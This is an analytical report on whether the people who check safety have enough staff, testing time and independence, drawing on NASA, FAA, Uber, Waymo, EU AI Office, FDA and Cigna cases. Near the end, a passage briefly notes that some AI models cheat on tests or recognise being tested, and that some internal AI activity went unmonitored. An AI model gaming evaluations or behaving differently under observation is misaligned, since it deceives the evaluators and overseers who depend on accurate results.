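Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch because the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets worked poorly in the cold and let hot gas escape. The presidential Rogers Commission titled its chapter on safety staff "The Silent Safety Program". NASA's chief engineer, who was responsible for safety and quality across the agency, had a headquarters staff of 20. One spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

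The commission concluded that staff cuts at headquarters and at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, had seriously limited the safety programme. Marshall's safety workforce shrank as the number of flights rose. Trend analysis was one task that suffered. O-rings had come back damaged from earlier flights, but hardly anyone had studied the pattern or compared it with temperature.

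A bigger team could have done that analysis, but it is much less certain that this would have stopped the launch, because some engineers had already seen the danger. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, argued against launching in such cold weather. Managers at Marshall challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers then overruled them. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative. Marshall's safety staff also reported to the people whose work they were meant to check, so an extra employee might have had little influence even if invited.

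A piece of insulating foam struck Columbia's left wing during its last launch, and engineers wanted images of the shuttle in orbit to see how bad the damage was. Managers did not pursue their requests. Safety representatives attended the important meetings during the flight, but according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), they went along with the analysis instead of questioning it. The foam had made a hole in the wing, which caused the shuttle to break up on its return to Earth.

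The board wrote at length about budget and staff cuts. The shuttle programme's workforce, including contractors, had shrunk by about two fifths between 1993 and 2002, and NASA had handed much of the daily work to a contractor. NASA had also cut the number of pre-launch checks that a government inspector had to make on the contractor's work from over 40,000 to about 8,500. The board criticised the inspection programme but listed it among problems that had not caused the accident.

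The board was more concerned that safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding, and that managers would not act until engineers proved the situation was unsafe. It recommended an independent technical authority with its own money and the power to decide whether a departure from the requirements was acceptable. Without that power, a larger group of safety representatives could have been just as quiet in the same meetings.

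### Remote inspections at United Airlines

In February 2026, the US Transportation Department's inspector general published an audit of how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees maintenance at United Airlines. The audit began after a series of incidents in 2024, including in-flight engine shutdowns and emergency landings, according to Gizmodo's *Watchdog Says FAA Lacks Resources to Properly Oversee United Airlines*. Unlike the other investigations, it does not trace a particular accident to a missed check. It is useful because the auditors examined the inspectors while they were still understaffed, without a disaster to bias the auditors' judgement.

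A third of the positions in the FAA office responsible for United were vacant. Shepardson reported for Reuters that four inspectors covered about 521 Boeing 737s, more than half of the airline's fleet, while three covered its 53 Boeing 767s. Each inspector therefore had about 130 aircraft on the 737 team and 18 on the 767 team. The FAA had been borrowing inspectors assigned to other aircraft to help with the 737s, but the auditors said it still could not complete all the required 737 checks. Two other inspectors oversaw an operation that handled more than 2,000 engines, and one of them was due to retire during the year.

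When the office lacked the staff for an inspection, FAA policy was to postpone it and record that resources were not available. Inspectors instead did many inspections remotely. AltexSoft's *Federal Audit Says FAA Short on Inspectors for United Maintenance Checks* puts the number at 109 of 273 in 2024, or about 40%.

Some items on an inspector's list can only be checked in person. Inspectors working remotely marked these "not observable", a label the FAA meant for things like a de-icing procedure, which an inspector cannot watch in summer. JDA Aviation Technology Solutions' *DOT IG points out that 2 FAA MX inspectors not keeping up* reprints an Aviation Week article in which the auditors call this use of the label improper.

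Labeling an inspection "postponed" lowers the coverage that managers see and gives the office a reason to ask for more staff, but an inspection labeled "remote" counts as done even if several items are marked "not observable." The FAA also feeds these records into models that it uses to decide where to inspect next. In *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* (2026), Behm, who then led the inspector general's office, warned that these models do not account for the added uncertainty of a remote inspection. An aircraft operation that nobody has properly inspected could therefore seem safer than it is and get fewer visits.

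This investigation blames staffing more directly than any of the others. *After United flights roll off tarmac, lose tires* (Yamat, 2026) also mentions high turnover, which makes it harder to replace lost experience. Three of the auditors' six recommendations concern staffing, including better matching inspectors' expertise to the aircraft United flies. The 737 figures suggest that the FAA could ease the worst of the pressure by reassigning inspectors, although an inspector trained on one aircraft cannot immediately take over another.

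The auditors found other problems that new hires would also face. Inspectors had trouble obtaining United's internal safety data and needed training in how to use it. At several airlines, according to Behm, they had also struggled to identify recurring hazards, partly because they did not consistently review earlier violations. The FAA agreed with five of the six recommendations. Its own special review of United, which ended in October 2024, had found no significant safety issues. That is somewhat reassuring, but the audit raises the question of how much the agency could see.

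### One operator instead of two

On 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software made a mistake. The operator was the last human check on an AI system in use, though the job differs from inspecting a building. Uber had recently halved the number of people doing it.

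Until October 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other monitored the system's performance and logged events. Uber then introduced an interface that made logging easier, and gave both jobs to the person at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its 2019 report that the interface had made monitoring simpler, but that removing the second operator demanded more of the remaining one. The change also removed a safeguard against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

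On the night of the crash, the operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up only about a second before the impact. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and did not correctly predict her path. Uber had designed the system to rely on the operator in an emergency and had disabled the car's factory-fitted automatic braking while its own software was driving.

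A second person in the car would probably have helped. They might have seen Herzberg, and the operator would have been less likely to watch a show with a colleague in the passenger seat. This is a stronger case for extra staff than most of the others, because recognising the missed hazard, a person in the road, took no special expertise.

Even so, the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the staff cut, as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, Uber's inadequate risk assessment, and its weak supervision of operators. Cameras recorded the operators in their cars, but Uber managers rarely checked the footage. When Uber returned to public roads that December, it put two people in each car again and turned the automatic braking back on.

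Robotaxi companies have since removed the operator from many of their cars. Staff in a remote centre help when a car gets confused, for example by telling it whether a lane is closed. Waymo, the largest US robotaxi company, told Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for around 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Cruise, a former rival, reported one for every 15 to 20 cars in 2023.

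Waymo's software drives the car and determines when to request help, so its assistants do not watch every car continuously. Their workload depends on how often requests come and how long each one takes to answer. If each car needed one minute of help an hour, an assistant with 43 cars would be busy for 43 minutes of that hour. If better software halved the number of requests, the same assistant could support twice as many cars with no more work. The ratios of cars to assistants therefore do not show that Waymo is less safe than Cruise was, or that it is 43 times worse than a car with one operator. But assistants cannot correct a mistake that the software fails to detect, as Uber's did, however many are hired.

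The average is also a poor guide to the worst day. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but sometimes sent a request to an assistant for confirmation. So many requests came in at once that the replies were delayed, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams. Waymo could have kept more assistants on duty for such an event, though most would have had little to do on a normal day. It chose instead to update the software so that the cars would recognise a power cut and handle junctions more decisively.

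## Staff numbers and testing time in AI oversight today

Nobody keeps a total count of the people who review AI systems. Public bodies are more likely to publish their total staff numbers than the number who examine models, and companies often publish neither. The EU's AI Office has the best-documented staffing because journalists and members of the European Parliament keep asking about it.

### The EU AI Office

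The AI Office had 145 staff in late July 2026, days before it gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. A Commission official quoted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) said that 38 of them worked in the AI safety unit, which oversees the most capable models, and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit. The other half had different jobs, such as promoting research and innovation.

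Other counts of the safety unit are close to this. Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* put it at 36 that same week, and Politico put it at 37, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*. Earlier in the year, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of parliament that the unit had over 40 staff, mostly with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. People joining and leaving could explain the differences.

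Campaigners want the EU AI Office to have 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, traces the number to the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for this work alone. Eight think tanks repeated the demand in an open letter, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). The figure should therefore be compared with the 36 to 40 people in the safety unit, or at most with the 72 in the safety and compliance units together. Comparing it with the office's total staff would wrongly suggest that campaigners want only 15 more people. The office would have to quadruple the smaller group or more than double the larger one.

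It has grown quickly before. When Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, called for over 200 staff around the start of 2025, only about 30 people were working on the AI Act. But according to Soares, the Commission has only proposed the next 38 posts, and they depend on the EU's 2027 budget. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described these extra staff as if they were about to start work. In a hiring notice, the European Commission (2026) estimates about 40 openings on the AI Act during 2027, all for contract staff, and reserves the right to postpone or stop recruitment. Even if all 38 joined the safety unit, it would have fewer than half of the 160.

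Pay is a large part of the EU AI Office's difficulty in hiring. In autumn 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that job postings offered salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, on which EU staff pay little tax. Technical workers at top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Staff must also be EU citizens, and recruitment takes months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The office then had just over 125 people and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year. The following July, it was about 15 short of that target.

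Senior posts also stayed empty for a long time. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported the appointment of Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official. Delescluse has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. The office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser. Applications for that post had closed in December 2024.

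The AI Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, included safety questions about outside evaluations, model security and the monitoring of models after release, according to Mondaq. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure test environments to examine models itself.

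More staff would not have removed every obstacle. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US imposed export controls, and an EU official admitted this could happen again, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. The office may also ask members of a scientific panel to evaluate a model. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). They are advisers with two-year terms, so they are not equivalent to 60 full-time reviewers.

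For now, the office has to choose its targets. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups pressing for firm enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. The Gujarat experiment supports this approach if the regulator knows where the worst problems are. But in Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control just because those risks make headlines.

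### Government institutes, notified bodies and the FDA

The UK AI Security Institute is much larger, with around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer. It began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It can pay above normal civil service rates and hires people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles. At least two people left the AI Office for the institute in 2025. The institute has no law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on testing and research, but they cannot order a developer to change or withdraw a model.

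The size of CAISI, its US counterpart, is harder to establish. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency with thousands of employees. It also borrows specialists from other agencies for tests on subjects such as nuclear and biological weapons, so counting only its own staff would understate how many people contribute to a test. Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in the 2024 budget, enough to pay a few dozen specialists at most.

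It is too early to judge the supply of notified bodies under the AI Act by counting them, because a national authority must first designate each one, and many countries were slow to set up their authorities. EU states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities responsible for the Act. By March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered only eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). This is indirect evidence of delay, because the contact point is the authority that supervises products on the market, and a different authority may designate notified bodies.

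The EU has run short of notified bodies before. When stricter rules for medical devices took effect in May 2021, only about 20 bodies were designated under them, compared with more than 50 under the old rules. Manufacturers faced long queues, and in 2023 the EU gave them until 2027 or 2028 to get new certificates for many existing devices. By 2025 about 50 bodies had the new designation. Notified bodies that also want to assess AI will need staff who understand it, and the EU's public list of these bodies does not show how many such staff each employs.

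The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, had authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices by early 2025. Its public list names the devices but does not show how many people reviewed them. In February 2025 the FDA dismissed some device reviewers, and within days it asked some of them to return. In late March the government announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs but spare the reviewers. Reviewers can still lose review time if they take over work that support staff used to do. In the formula for hours per item, h then falls while c stays the same, so a count of reviewers before and after the cuts would not reveal the loss.

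| Body | Staff | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, all units | 145 | July 2026 | Soares |
| Its AI safety unit | 36 to just over 40 | 2026 | Stan, Pisonero Hernández |
| Its regulation and compliance unit | 34 | July 2026 | Soares |
| EU scientific panel | 60 outside experts | June 2026 | ERA Portal Austria |
| UK AI Security Institute | About 250, of whom about 90 technical | August 2025 | Transformer |

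### Days instead of weeks

Third-party evaluators also depend on how long a developer lets them use a model before release. In July 2026, some testers said they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several evaluators often had to share one connection to the model, with a cap on usage.

An invented example shows how these two limits combine. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 attempts on average, and four evaluators equally share a connection that allows 1,000 attempts a day. In ten days, each evaluator can make 2,500 attempts and has a 92% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. In three days, each can make only 750 attempts, and the chance drops to 53%. Hiring more staff would not raise an evaluator's cap. A larger staff might choose the 750 attempts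 more cleverly, but choosing them also takes time.

Testing has also become more expensive. Larger tests use more computing power, and evaluators need harder tests because many models now get very high scores on routine cybersecurity tests. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a test in which models must find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments also bid for it. Buying information about 20 flaws for a test would cost $1 million to $2 million, not including the cost of running the test.

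Axios does not say how many testers had this experience or which developers were involved, so its report cannot show what is typical. Similar complaints about short testing periods had already appeared in April 2025, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with the newer o3. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

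In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous" and suggested that reports of reduced testing were not very fair. OpenAI also told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That argument is reasonable for tests that staff used to run by hand, since a computer can repeat them overnight, but weaker for problems that nobody has thought to test for, like those that took GPT-4's testers two months to find.

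Some evaluators want to stop tying their work to the launch date. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a model can do harm during training or internal testing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed, so outsiders should start testing during training. This would take some pressure off the last few days before a launch. But evaluators would have more versions of each model to examine, so they would need more staff or more automation.

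### What developers disclose about safety staff

Developers publish little about the size of their safety teams. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its policy on severe risks and described the role of its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, but did not name the members. According to Obsolete, OpenAI had also spread its work on such risks across several teams.

Headcounts are harder to interpret when oversight work is split up. One company might count only the people who test models for dangerous abilities, while another might include engineers who build content filters. The few published figures can also be narrow. In 2024 a former OpenAI researcher told Fortune that the number of staff there focused on the long-term safety of very advanced AI had dropped from about 30 to 16. This was one person's estimate, and it left out people working on more immediate risks.

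California's S.B. 53 requires large frontier developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved, but not to say how many employees did the work or how long they had. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes somewhat further, since companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the people who manage severe risks enough staff, money and computing power. The AI Office can ask whether they have done so, but the public may never see the answer.

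A system card usually lists the tests that a developer ran and their results. It rarely includes the hours spent on them or the tests that staff wanted to run but could not finish.

### Automated risk reviews at Meta

Meta has gone further than most companies in replacing human reviewers. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. Meta uses these assessments to judge whether new features and other product changes could invade users' privacy or cause other harm. Until then, human reviewers had to approve a change before it went ahead.

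Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision that lists risks and requirements. Before launch, the team itself confirms that it has met the requirements. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation, telling staff that automated controls had reduced the need for manual reviews.

Meta says that it automates only low-risk decisions, audits those decisions, and still uses human experts for new or complicated issues. A Meta executive also said that the system applies rules that experts have written and that AI does not make the risk decisions. This would be a sensible use of scarce reviewers if Meta sorts the cases correctly, because they would have more time for the difficult ones. But the documents NPR saw showed that Meta was considering automation in sensitive areas too, including AI safety and risks to young people.

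The questionnaire is a likely weak point. The people who fill it in want to launch their product, and they may not recognise a risk that an experienced reviewer would ask about. If they leave that risk out, the system may classify the change as low-risk, and then no expert will see it.

Audits could reveal how often this happens if people independently recheck a random sample of the approvals. If they recheck 300 and find no serious mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%. A rate just under 1% would still mean nearly 100 serious mistakes in every 10,000 approvals. Meta would have to publish the size and results of its audits for outsiders to judge whether the automated reviews are as good as the old ones.

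### Whether AI tools can make up for scarce staff

Some of the best evidence that AI can save reviewers' time comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast cancer screening trial with about 80,000 women (Lång et al., 2023). Two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, software rated each scan for risk, and generally only the riskiest went to two radiologists. One radiologist read each of the others with the software's help. Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group but found 244 cancers there, compared with 203 in the other group, which was almost the same size. A later follow-up found no increase in cancers that appeared between screenings, which might have risen if the lighter reviews had missed more.

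Checks on software also show promise. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compared how well a specially trained model and paid human reviewers found subtle mistakes that people had inserted into computer code. The model caught more of the mistakes, but it also reported problems that did not exist. People who worked with the model reported fewer false problems than the model did alone. Models have become much better with code since then.

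In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff Elsa, an AI assistant for tasks such as summarising documents and comparing product labels. The following month, employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented research. The FDA's commissioner replied that staff did not have to use it. Such an assistant saves reviewers little time if they have to check everything it writes, but if they don't check, its mistakes could end up in their decisions.

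In the search model, a good tool reduces τ, the average time needed to find a defect. It may reduce τ a lot for familiar defects, such as a common coding error, but hardly at all for a kind of failure that nobody has described. Warnings also take time to check. If a tool raises 400 warnings about a model and a person needs half an hour to check each one, checking them all takes 200 hours, more than the 120 hours a month that each reviewer had in the earlier example.

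Reviewing AI models with AI is also harder than reading scans because evaluators rarely get a clear answer about a model, while the Swedish researchers could learn from later diagnoses which scans had shown cancer. Some models cheat on tests or recognise that they are being tested, as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. A reviewing model that resembles the one under review might also share its blind spots. Automated checks can leave gaps too. An outside assessment in 2026 found that part of OpenAI's internal AI activity was unmonitored, and the company has since widened its coverage.

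AI tools can therefore do a lot of reviewers' routine work, and a small team that uses them well could outperform a larger one that does not. There is much weaker evidence that these tools can replace the people who decide what to test, investigate a surprising result or argue against a release. The tools also help developers build more models and features, so reviewers who work twice as fast are no better off if developers produce twice as much.

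### Figures that would show whether capacity is sufficient

A headcount is informative only when compared with the amount of work. Suppose that 20 of the 38 people in the AI Office's safety unit evaluate models, and that each has 120 hours a month for it, or 2,400 hours in total. If ten developers each release an important model every two months, five models arrive per month and each can get 480 hours of evaluation.

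Whether that is enough depends on how long a proper evaluation takes. If it takes 300 hours, the team has time to spare, but at 1,000 hours it can properly evaluate fewer than half of the models. A supervisory staff of 160 with the same share of evaluators could complete about ten 1,000-hour evaluations a month, twice as many as it would need. But if developers released new models four times as often, 160 would be too few. All these inputs except the staff numbers are invented, and an outsider would need the real ones to judge whether 160 is the right target.

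The most useful figures would be the number of models and major updates due for review, including those developers use only internally, and the hours qualified reviewers spent on each. The number of working days between an evaluator's first access and the release would show how rushed the work was. For automated reviews, the equivalent would be how often people disagree with the results when they recheck a random sample.

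Evaluators could publish some of this without revealing anything confidential about a model. METR listed what OpenAI gave it for the review of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other evaluators could do the same, and add the dates of their access and the tests they planned but had no time to run.

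## Deadlines, quotas and targets for reviewers

Managers want to know what reviewers do with their staff, hours and days of access, and the easiest things to count are finished reviews and missed deadlines. If pay, promotion or funding depends on those counts, reviewers have a reason to improve them by doing less of the work that nobody counts.

### When speed earns a reward and care does not

In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs that combine several tasks, some of which the employer can measure much better than others. Reviewing is such a job, because the employer knows at once whether a review was late but may never learn whether it was careful.

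A small invented example shows the logic. Let s be the effort a reviewer puts into finishing quickly, and q the effort put into looking carefully. The employer pays a bonus of p for each unit of s. It cannot observe q and so pays nothing for it, but the reviewer takes pride in careful work and values each unit of it as much as a bonus of 6. Both kinds of effort are tiring, and more of one makes the other more tiring, because they compete for the same hours and attention. The reviewer adds effort to each task until another unit would be as tiring as it is rewarding. With simple numbers for the tiredness, that happens when

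s + q/2 = p

q + s/2 = 6

The table shows the solutions to these equations for four bonus sizes. The last two columns show the total value of the effort to the employer, counting each unit of speed as 1 and excluding the cost of the bonus.

| Bonus for speed (p) | Effort on speed (s) | Effort on care (q) | Value if a unit of care is worth 1 | Value if a unit of care is worth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
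| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 14 |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 |

Each increase of 3 in the bonus adds four units of speed and removes two units of care. A bigger bonus therefore helps only if a unit of care is worth less than two units of speed. With the highest bonus, the reviewer works twice as hard as with the lowest but takes no care. A manager would see only that the reviewer is busy and punctual.

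Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to explain why a fixed salary can be best even when good measures of output exist and staff respond strongly to bonuses. They also consider giving the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. On a review team, a coordinator could be responsible for the schedule while the examiners have no speed target.

A bonus for speed reduces care only if the two compete for reviewers' effort. It may do no harm if reviewers can save time by skipping pointless meetings, or if a well-organised file makes a review both faster and better. Only evidence from real reviewers can show how much care they give up for speed.

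### Drug approvals just before a deadline

Some of the best-known evidence comes from the FDA's approval of new drugs. Before 1992 the agency had no effective time limit. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers, and in return the FDA promised to decide nine in ten applications on time. The limit was 12 months for a standard drug, later cut to 10, and six months for a "priority" drug. Missing the target could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. A drug that was already late could no longer count towards the target, so the agency had much less reason to hurry it.

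Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the review deadline with drugs that it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if, after approval, it left the market for safety reasons or received a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest label warning. In the first published version, 14% of the near-deadline drugs had such a problem, compared with 3% of the others. The odds of a safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the near-deadline drugs, and the odds of a new black-box warning were 4.4 times as high.

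The FDA disputed the finding in a letter to the same journal. Its economist Clark Nardinelli and two colleagues pointed out mistakes in the data and argued that the agency's records did not support the result. Carpenter admitted that the study had left out four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records were missing many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved near the deadline, 15% had a severe problem, compared with 5% of 226 others.

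After the correction, the ratio between the two groups was three, down from nearly five. Fifteen percent of 88 drugs is about 13, and 5% of 226 is about 11. With counts this small, reclassifying a few warnings can change the ratio a lot, which is why the two sides argued over individual drugs.

In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) used a longer run of data than Carpenter's earlier work and showed that the deadlines had changed when the FDA made decisions. Among priority drugs still under review, the chance of approval was eight times as high in the sixth month, when the deadline fell, as in the fourth. By the eighth month, it had dropped almost twelvefold. Before the deadlines existed, approval had been less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth or the eighth.

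Among 337 drugs that the FDA approved between 1993 and 2007, those approved in the last two months before their review deadlines had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. These figures account for differences in the disease, the drug's priority status and the company's experience.

Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so end up close to the deadline, which could explain why they look worse than drugs that the FDA approved early. But the comparison group also includes drugs that it approved after the deadline, many of which were presumably difficult too. Carpenter and colleagues also report similar results when they compare the drugs with those that reached the same stage of review before 1992.

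They suspect the damage happens at the end of the process, when officials settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing known risks. A rushed reviewer may be right to approve a drug but set the dose too high or leave out a warning. If they are right, an agency could reduce the harm by starting work on the label earlier, without moving the deadline.

FDA staff have continued to disagree. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli published a comment on the 2012 paper, titled *Time Enough for Safety*, and a larger group from the agency later did its own study. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2017) examined 219 drugs that companies submitted from late 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. Eleven later left the market over safety and 30 acquired a boxed warning. Neither outcome was associated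 with when in the review period the FDA had approved the drug. The researchers conclude that reviewers may be unable to see these problems in the data they have before approval, which would mean that more time would not help.

The agency has an interest in that conclusion, though its staff also have the best records. More seriously, a study with 11 withdrawals could easily miss a real difference. The study also leaves out drugs from the first years of the deadlines.

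A study in the medical journal JAMA covered 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. According to the abstract reproduced in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*, products approved near the deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of other products, while those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest. The risk seems to rise when a review needs more time than the deadline allows. Speed was apparently not dangerous in itself, perhaps because the FDA finishes quickly when the evidence is clear.

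The deadline effect is probably real, but its size is much less certain. A doubling of the risk is more plausible than a sevenfold increase.

### The December rush

Reviewers also hurry to meet dates that no law or manager has set. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 15% of US drug approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, about twice the share of an average month. In a sample from the EU, the UK, Japan, China and South Korea, the figure was 21%. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month. They rose before Thanksgiving only in the US, and before Lunar New Year only in Asia.

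Official targets cannot easily explain this pattern. The FDA reports its approvals by financial year, which ends in September, so officials trying to meet an annual target would rush then. Cohen and colleagues think people want to finish outstanding work before a break.

Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The excess was larger in years when December had an unusually large share of approvals, as one would expect if a heavier year-end workload made reviews worse. The December drugs were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to be timing their applications to benefit from the rush.

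Reports of adverse effects are a crude measure because a popular drug attracts more of them, but the US result held after the researchers adjusted for how widely people used each drug. Their estimate that hurried reviews lead to between 1,400 and 9,000 additional deaths a year in the US and EU is much less certain, because it assumes that the drugs caused the reported deaths and that an unhurried review would have prevented the additional ones.

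A hurried reviewer could in principle get through pending applications by rejecting drugs, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that officials lean towards approval because politicians and the press treat approvals as a sign of productivity. A rejection brings immediate complaints from the company and sometimes from patients, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear.

### Why reviewers have deadlines at all

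Slow reviews can also cause deaths. If a drug prevents 100 deaths a month, approving it a year late leads to 1,200 more deaths. The average FDA review took 33 months in 1991 and 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The deadlines were only part of the reason, since the fees also paid for more staff, but patients got useful drugs more than a year sooner. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a brief from a US technology think tank, cites the COVID-19 vaccines as evidence of what a faster process can achieve.

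Without a deadline, reviewers may be too slow out of self-interest. Approving a harmful drug may cause a scandal with identifiable victims, but if an official spends another year reviewing a good one, hardly anyone will know who died waiting. The reviewer in the table with a bonus of only 3 put no effort into finishing.

Without a deadline, an agency can also block an application by never deciding on it. An agency that rejects an application normally has to give reasons, which the applicant can challenge. If it keeps asking for one more study instead, the applicant has no decision to appeal, and a small company may run out of money. A deadline limits the agency's power to do this. Carpenter and colleagues note that for decades the FDA's critics complained mainly about its slowness, not its rejections. They accept that the FDA's deadlines may have done more good than harm overall.

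Even if the FDA was too cautious in general, Cohen and colleagues argue that relaxing the standard for all drugs would make more sense than being less careful only in December or only in the last two months of a review. To deal with the rush, they suggest capping a month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months, or holding drugs approved in a busy period for a second look before they go on sale.

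The consequences of missing a deadline matter as much as its length. If reviewers lose all credit for a case once the deadline passes, they have a strong reason to approve it just before then and no reason to hurry afterward. A penalty that grows slowly with each week of delay would avoid both problems. An agency could also let reviewers extend the deadline if they explain in writing what they still need to find out, which makes it harder to stall without giving reasons. AI evaluators often face a harsher limit, because a developer can release its model on the planned date whether or not they have finished.

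### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2-second review

Time pressure pushed patent examiners, and apparently drug reviewers, towards approval. In health insurance, it can push reviewing doctors towards denial, because a denial saves the company money and may take only a click.

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the insurer Cigna used software called PxDx to check claims for certain cheap tests and treatments against a list of conditions for which it considered them necessary. The software sent mismatches to company doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files, according to former employees. Doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal records.

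At that pace, all 300,000 denials took the doctors about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the two months, which would take about 40 hours. A doctor signed every denial, but the reviews had almost no depth. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had cleared.

The opening case in ProPublica's report shows that a slower review could reach a different conclusion. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test, although the result had confirmed that the patient was deficient. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, partly because the patient's records did not show an earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found that the test was justified.

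Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors refused payment without examining claims. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx is simple matching software, not AI, that it covers about 50 low-cost procedures, and that Cigna pays the vast majority of the claims the software checks. The review happens after treatment, so it does not stop anyone from getting care. Denials through PxDx make up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims.

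These points suggest the harm was limited but do not answer the main criticism. A share of all claims does not show how many denials were wrong. Cigna also compared PxDx to checks in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, but according to ProPublica those checks reject claims with incorrect codes and do not involve medical judgements.

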